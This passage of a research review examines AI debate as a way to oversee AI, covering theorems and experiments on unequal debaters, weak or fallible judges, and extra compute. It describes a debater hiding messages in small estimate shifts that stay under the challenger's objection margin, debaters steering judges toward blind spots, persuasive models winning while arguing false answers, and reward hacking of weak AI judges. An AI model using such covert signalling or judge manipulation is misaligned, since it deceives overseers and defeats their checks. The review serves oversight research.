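These theorems are all about whether the judge reaches the right answer, but a debater can also care about what else the judge comes to believe. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and an AI can prove it in several ways. It may choose the evidence that hints at neglected maintenance. Everything it says is true and the verdict is correct, but it has also influenced the judge's view of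 who was to blame, which nobody asked about.

Holland and colleagues studied this in the probabilistic version of doubly-efficient debate. The challenger objects only if the proposer's estimate differs from its own by more than a fixed margin. Within that margin, the proposer can raise its estimates slightly to send one hidden message or lower them to send another. If the changes are small enough, its chance of winning shifts by little more than one percentage point. The information about the message in the record grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, where Δ is the size of the change and T is the number of steps, until the record contains all of it. A proposer that halves the change to be safer needs four times as many steps.

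Extra compute can widen this freedom. Each debater estimates a probability by random sampling, and more samples make the estimates less noisy. Suppose the true probability is 50%, the margin is 5 percentage points, and the proposer shifts its estimate by 3. Holland and colleagues' formula gives the shift about an 84% chance of escaping objection at a given step if each debater takes 1,250 samples, and about a 98% chance if each takes 5,000. The proposer can go closer to the margin because random error is less likely to push it over. Both debaters have the extra compute in this calculation, so giving the opponent equal compute does not prevent such shifts.

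Holland and colleagues propose letting the challenger object to the average error over many steps. Random errors mostly cancel in an average, but a steady shift in one direction remains. Averaging over 100 steps can reveal a shift about a tenth as large as the smallest one detectable by checking a single step. But the judge then has to examine all 100 steps, so debate saves less time.

### Fallible judges, imperfect training and unequal skill

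The theorems generally treat the judge's answer to a small enough question as the truth, or at least as the standard that the debaters have to meet. Real judges make mistakes, and repeating a debate gives them more chances to do so. The 300 debates expose a false answer 99% of the time if the judge makes no mistakes. If the judge is wrong about 1% of the final claims, an honest proposer has about a 95% chance of losing at least one of the 300, so a single loss no longer proves that the answer was false. People would have to compare loss rates instead. An honest proposer would lose 1% of its debates and a dishonest one might lose only 2.5%, so telling them apart would take many more debates. A dishonest proposer that knew the judge's blind spots could lose even less often by steering debates towards them.

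Irving and colleagues raised a similar worry in 2018, that people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, so a false but familiar claim may survive a good rebuttal. They suggested taking a majority vote among several judges, or training people to judge better. Judges may also need a minimum level of ability for debate to help them much, an idea that *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) traces to a 2019 paper by Irving and Amanda Askell. Nobody knows whether people are above that level for the questions that matter.

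Training may not find a winning honest strategy even when one exists. Irving and colleagues described how training could go in circles: both systems learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then one of them starts lying again and wins for a while. A dominant strategy should be easier to learn than one that depends on the opponent, which is a practical reason to prefer the October 2026 protocol.

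*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) models how debaters learn when they don't know in advance how the judge decides and have to work it out from one verdict at a time. In some cases, debaters that try to beat each other never learn the right answers, whereas debaters that cooperate learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. When a system learns from labelled answers, k wrong labels add only a little more than k mistakes. But in some debate problems, k wrong verdicts lead to a number of mistakes proportional to d × k, where d is the number the best learner would make with a perfect judge. These are worst cases, and practical training may go better, but they show that a small error rate in the judge doesn't guarantee a small error rate in the system it trains.

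The theorems also measure strength almost entirely in compute, which leaves out much of what makes a good lawyer. In the theorems, the judge's response to a final claim doesn't depend on how skilfully a debater led up to it, whereas a real judge may be swayed by confidence, order and emphasis even when every statement is true. The honest debater needs skill too, to find an argument that is short or robust enough for the rules to protect. None of the theorems covers a weaker debater who knows the answer but fails to find such an argument.

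## What experiments show about unequal AI debaters

An AI debate can be unequal because one debater argues better, because one has more compute, or because the judge is weaker than both. Most experiments have tested only the effect of a weaker judge, because the original proposal has a system debate a copy of itself. The theorems about compute describe ideal debaters, so they don't show how real language models fare when one is better prepared than the other. The best evidence on that comes from a December 2023 tournament between models that are now several generations old.

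### A tournament of mismatched debaters

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), AI models debated questions about science-fiction stories. Each question came with the correct answer and a tempting wrong one. The debaters could read the story, but the judge, another AI model, could not. In each of three rounds, the debaters wrote their arguments at the same time. They could quote the story, and software showed the judge which quotations were genuine.

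Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters from four models: GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo from OpenAI, and Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3 from Anthropic. Some debaters wrote one draft of each argument. Others wrote 2 to 32 drafts, and GPT-4-Turbo picked the most persuasive without having seen the story. Some also revised their arguments after reading criticism of them. Each debater faced four opponents, and in each match, each debater argued both answers to 291 questions.

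The Elo rating, which comes from chess, turns these results into one score per debater. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win this share of their debates:

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁) / 400))

Debaters with equal ratings should each win 50% of their debates against each other, and a debater with a 400-point lead should win 91%. Khan and colleagues chose the ratings that best predicted the actual results. Only differences between ratings matter, so they set Claude 2.1 with one draft at zero. Across all their AI judges, GPT-4-Turbo with 16 drafts had a rating of 141 and GPT-3.5-Turbo with 16 drafts had −60. The gap is 201 points, and 10^(−201/400) is about 0.31, so GPT-4-Turbo should win 1/1.31, or 76%, of debates between the two.

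Being right can't explain that figure, because both debaters argue for the correct answer equally often. If the judge always picked the correct answer, each would win exactly half the debates.

These two debaters never met, but some similar pairs did. The published results give only each debater's average win rate over both sides, but this sets a minimum for how often the stronger one won when arguing for the wrong answer. Suppose it won 82% of its debates overall. Even if it won every debate in which it argued for the right answer, it must have won 64% of the others, because 100% and 64% average to 82%. The table gives this minimum for the three most lopsided matches, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge.

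| Stronger debater | Weaker debater | Stronger debater's average win rate | Minimum win rate when arguing the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, 32 drafts | GPT-3.5-Turbo, 8 drafts | 81.9% | 64% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, 4 drafts and a revision | GPT-3.5-Turbo, 2 drafts | 82.9% | 66% |
| Claude 2.1, 1 draft and a revision | GPT-3.5-Turbo, 1 draft | 86.5% | 73% |

In all three matches, the judge sided with the stronger debater in most of the debates where that debater defended a false answer. The true figures are higher if the stronger debater lost any debates in which it defended the correct answer.

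The advantage was smaller when other models judged the same debates. In the first match, the stronger debater won 75% of the debates when Claude 2.1 judged and 70% when GPT-3.5-Turbo did, which lowers the minimums to 49% and 39%. Khan and colleagues found that better judges distinguish more sharply between good and bad debaters. This usually helps them find the truth, but it may also make them more responsive to a skilled debater who is wrong.

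### What extra drafts bought

A debater that writes many drafts and keeps the best one uses more compute on its argument. In several of the tournament's matches, two copies of the same model differed only in the number of drafts, so these matches come close to testing unequal compute directly. The table gives the share of debates won by the copy with more drafts.

| Match | GPT-4-Turbo judging | Claude 2.1 judging | GPT-3.5-Turbo judging |
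|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, 16 drafts against 1 | 77.4% | 72.8% | 64.3% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, 4 drafts against 1 | 62.1% | 63.5% | 59.2% |
| Claude 2.1, 4 drafts against 1 | 59.9% | 58.5% | 54.9% |
| Claude 2.1, 16 drafts against 4 | 55.6% | 52.4% | 54.8% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, 16 drafts against 4 | 53.4% | 52.4% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, 32 drafts against 8 | 50.9% | 49.6% | 50.1% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo with 16 drafts had a large advantage over a copy of itself with fewer. With GPT-4-Turbo judging, the 16-draft version must have won at least 55% of the debates in which it argued for the wrong answer. GPT-4-Turbo gained much less from extra drafts as a debater, and Khan and colleagues found that its skill stopped improving beyond 16. However, GPT-4-Turbo with 16 drafts never faced GPT-4-Turbo with one, so the tournament doesn't show directly how much the first few extra drafts helped it.

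These matches overstate what compute alone can do. GPT-4-Turbo chose the best drafts, so a GPT-3.5-Turbo debater with 16 drafts had help from a stronger model. GPT-4-Turbo was also the main judge, so the same model usually chose the drafts and decided the debate. When other models judged, the 16-draft copy's win rate fell from 77% to 73% or 64%, depending on the judge. Part of its advantage therefore probably came from choosing drafts that suited the judge, much as an employer gains from knowing the arbitrators.

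Khan and colleagues limited every argument to 150 words, so a debater with more drafts could write a better argument but not a much longer one. They had found that AI judges preferred longer arguments, even when they were worse. In a small tournament with debaters told to write 100, 200 or 300 words, ratings rose with length. Without a limit, a debater with more compute might win just by writing more. It could also make its opponent spend compute on reading and answering, as a litigant can by sending too many documents.

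An equal word limit is a useful safeguard, but like a court's page limit on briefs, it restricts what reaches the judge and leaves preparation unequal. The GPT-3.5-Turbo copy with 16 drafts won 77% of its debates even though both sides had the same word limit.

Extra rounds didn't make AI judges more accurate either. When Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds between equal debaters, the judges were most accurate after one or two. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, accuracy clearly fell after that, while with GPT-4-Turbo it stayed about the same.

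### Why stronger debaters can still help the judge

The study's best-known result seems to contradict the tournament. When two copies of the same model debated, the judge was more accurate if the model had a higher Elo rating. With two copies of GPT-4-Turbo writing 16 drafts each, AI judges chose the correct answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% when they heard no arguments.

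The two results are consistent. Khan and colleagues also rated each debater separately for arguing correct and incorrect answers. To predict whether the correct answer wins, they put one debater's correct rating and the other's incorrect rating into the Elo formula. More persuasive models had higher ratings for both kinds of answer, but also a bigger gap between their two ratings.

In an invented example, a strong debater has a rating of 250 when it is right and 100 when it is wrong. A weak debater has ratings of 0 and −50.

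| Arguing the correct answer | Arguing the wrong answer | Lead of the correct side | Chance that the judge picks the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak debater | Weak debater | 50 points | 57% |
| Strong debater | Strong debater | 150 points | 70% |
| Strong debater | Weak debater | 300 points | 85% |
| Weak debater | Strong debater | −100 points | 36% |

Replacing two weak debaters with two strong ones raises the judge's accuracy from 57% to 70%, but strengthening only the dishonest debater lowers it to 36%. The headline result compares the first two rows, and later researchers have often measured accuracy the same way. For example, *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) defines a judge's accuracy by debates between two identical copies of a model. This is sensible if developers will only ever use copies with equal compute, but it doesn't measure what happens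 in the last row.

Even when the debaters were equal, an honest debater that lost had usually argued poorly. Human judges picked the wrong answer in 12% of debates. Khan and colleagues read all of these debates and found that the honest debater had chosen poor quotations in 67% of them and had failed to answer its opponent properly in 26%. Often the honest debater never quoted a sentence in the story that would have settled the question. A weaker honest debater would presumably make such mistakes more often.

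Khan and colleagues also tested the extreme case of inequality, a debater with no opponent. In this format, called consultancy, a single AI argues for an answer that is right half of the time, and the judge asks it questions. Human judges were right 78% of the time and AI judges 54%. AI judges became less accurate as the consultant became more persuasive, but when two equally skilled AIs debated each other, AI judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive.

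The honest side may also owe part of its advantage to how developers train their models. Khan and colleagues found that debaters assigned a wrong answer often conceded, even when instructed not to. The researchers rewrote the instructions to make this rarer, but a model that was willing to deceive might still do much better. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports that judges were more accurate with skilled human debaters than with weak AI ones, but cautions that the dishonest humans may have missed winning strategies or given up too easily.

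### Skill and belief when there is no right answer

A debater who defends a false answer may believe it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tried to separate belief from truth by using moral dilemmas and other questions with no agreed answer. They asked four models each question several times and in different words, and kept the 145 questions on which every model gave a stable opinion. The models then debated each other in every pairing, and each argued both positions before a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

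The debaters were clearly unequal. OpenAI's o3 won more than 70% of its debates and had an Elo rating of 111, while Claude Sonnet 4 was rated 13, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were below zero. Skill therefore affected who won even when neither side had the advantage of being right. The judge's own leanings also mattered a good deal, since on a typical question it picked the same position in about 84% of the debates, whichever model defended it.

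All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues see this as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But it also suggests that a debater who is sincerely wrong would be at less of a disadvantage than one who is lying. If two copies of a model share a false belief, the copy assigned the correct answer has to argue against its own opinion, and the advantage of arguing sincerely may go to the copy defending the wrong answer.

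It is unclear why debaters win more often when they argue for positions they hold. When GPT-5-chat compared single arguments by the same model, it rated those that went against the model's beliefs as clearer and more relevant.

The debaters were also unequal when they spoke in turn, because the judge favoured the second speaker in nearly every pairing. Having both write at the same time, as Khan and colleagues did, removes that advantage.

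### When the judge is the weaker party

In the story debates, the judge's only disadvantage was not seeing the text. In the cases that matter most for supervising AI, the judge may have all the information and still not understand it. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, mostly with Gemini 1.5 Pro as both debaters. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. But when the judge could see everything, debate had little or no advantage over the judge answering alone. Stronger debaters still made judges more accurate, though by less than in the story debates, and extra drafts had little effect on accuracy.

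*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) treats supervision as a game between an overseer and the system it oversees. In debate, the judge oversees the debaters. On a test built around common misconceptions, more capable models had higher ratings as judges but about the same ratings as debaters, so a smarter judge gains more than smarter debaters do. Engels and colleagues expected the debaters' ratings to stay flat because debaters work against each other. The flat ratings are therefore no reason to think that a debater would gain nothing if it alone became stronger.

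Engels and colleagues also estimated how well supervision would work in a chain, where a trusted model checks a stronger one, which then checks a still stronger one. Over a gap of 400 Elo points in general ability, a chain using debate would succeed 51.7% of the time, compared with at most 13.5% for the three other games they studied.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) helps explain why debate works with some weak judges and not others. In the study, one copy of a model proposes a solution to a coding or logic problem, and another copy decides whether to agree with it. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. The last column shows how much the judge's score improves compared with hearing only the proposer. The score is out of 100 and gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

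| Debaters | Judge | Problems the debater solves alone | Problems the judge solves alone | Gain from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

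The last two results are indistinguishable from no effect. The gap in problem-solving ability doesn't explain the pattern, since it was wider in the last pair than in the first. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it. It is hard to say which condition matters more, because there were only five pairs and both conditions failed together.

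A weak honest critic might know no more than the judge about where a strong opponent's answer goes wrong, in which case its criticism would probably add little. Elasky and colleagues found that a single criticism gave nearly all the benefit, and that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. A format with one short exchange might therefore keep the judge as accurate while giving a richer debater fewer chances to use its extra compute.

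People may be better than weak AI models at learning from a debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked judges about little-known scientific and technological developments, then showed them a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, limited to 100 words a turn. About half of the human judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but hearing a single AI argue for one answer didn't help. The accuracy of groups of human judges, with votes weighted by confidence, rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

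Debate had mixed effects on the AI judges' accuracy. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 also fell, from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance. The larger models already knew most of the answers, so debate had less room to help them than to help people. In another test, Carro and colleagues told the AI judges to start from a true belief half the time and a false one the other half. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%. These gains of about 10 and 7 points were real but well below the 16 points that human judges gained. The study's title is a little too sweeping, but its warning against relying entirely on AI judges seems fair.

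Training can also make equal debaters unequal. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. Without an opponent, the model quickly learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. When a critic argued against the model, the judge stayed accurate throughout training. But unless the researchers restrained the debaters, the critic risked learning to fool the judge too. Debaters that begin equal may therefore need continued balancing if they have different roles.

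### The missing test of unequal compute

No published experiment appears to have given one of two identical debaters more compute and measured how often that debater wins when it is wrong. The matches between copies with different numbers of drafts come closest, but their results don't separate debates in which the copy with more drafts was right from those in which it was wrong.

Two papers from 2026 address related questions. *Think More or Read More?* measures compute carefully, but its debaters cooperate by reading each other's answers and voting. With the same total compute, voting among independent attempts did at least as well as debate in 93% of 980 comparisons, largely because reading other models' answers uses compute that could go to reasoning. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* presents a formal model in which two AI advisers and their judge can each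 have a different level of capability. Capability in this model determines how accurately each one answers before any discussion, so it isn't a measure of compute.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers would take two copies of a current model and give one 4, 16 or 64 times as many tokens (the pieces of words a model reads and writes) for private reasoning. Each copy would argue both answers to every question under the same word limit, and researchers would report the results separately for each side. With 400 questions for each combination, the margin of error on a win rate would be about five percentage points.

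The model that picks the best drafts should be different from the judge, or the experiment would again mix the effect of compute with the effect of knowing the judge. A separate set of debates could let debaters rehearse before a copy of the judge, to measure how much that knowledge helps. The researchers should also train the debaters to argue wrong answers as hard as right ones, because a debater that concedes makes honesty look like a bigger advantage than it is. The experiment should include human judges as well as AI ones.

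The questions should include some with short arguments that a debater can check in full, some whose answers still hold despite a few errors, and some that need a long chain of reasoning in which a single error invalidates the conclusion. Extra compute should help a dishonest debater most on the last kind, where there is little protection even in theory. If it helped just as much on the short arguments, the debaters would be failing to use the protection that is available in theory.

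The most useful number would be how much extra compute a dishonest debater needs to cancel the honest side's advantage. Suppose that with equal compute, the honest side leads by 100 Elo points and wins 64% of debates, and that each doubling of compute adds 40 points to the honest side or 30 to the dishonest side. If both sides get ten times as much compute, the honest side wins 68% of debates. If only the dishonest side does, it gains about 100 points, which cancels the lead, and each side wins half. With more than ten times the honest side's compute, the dishonest side would win most debates.

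These numbers are invented, and real gains may not keep adding up like this. GPT-4-Turbo stopped benefiting from extra drafts at about 16, so extra compute might stop helping a dishonest debater before it caught up. Newer models that reason at length before they answer may reach that point much later.
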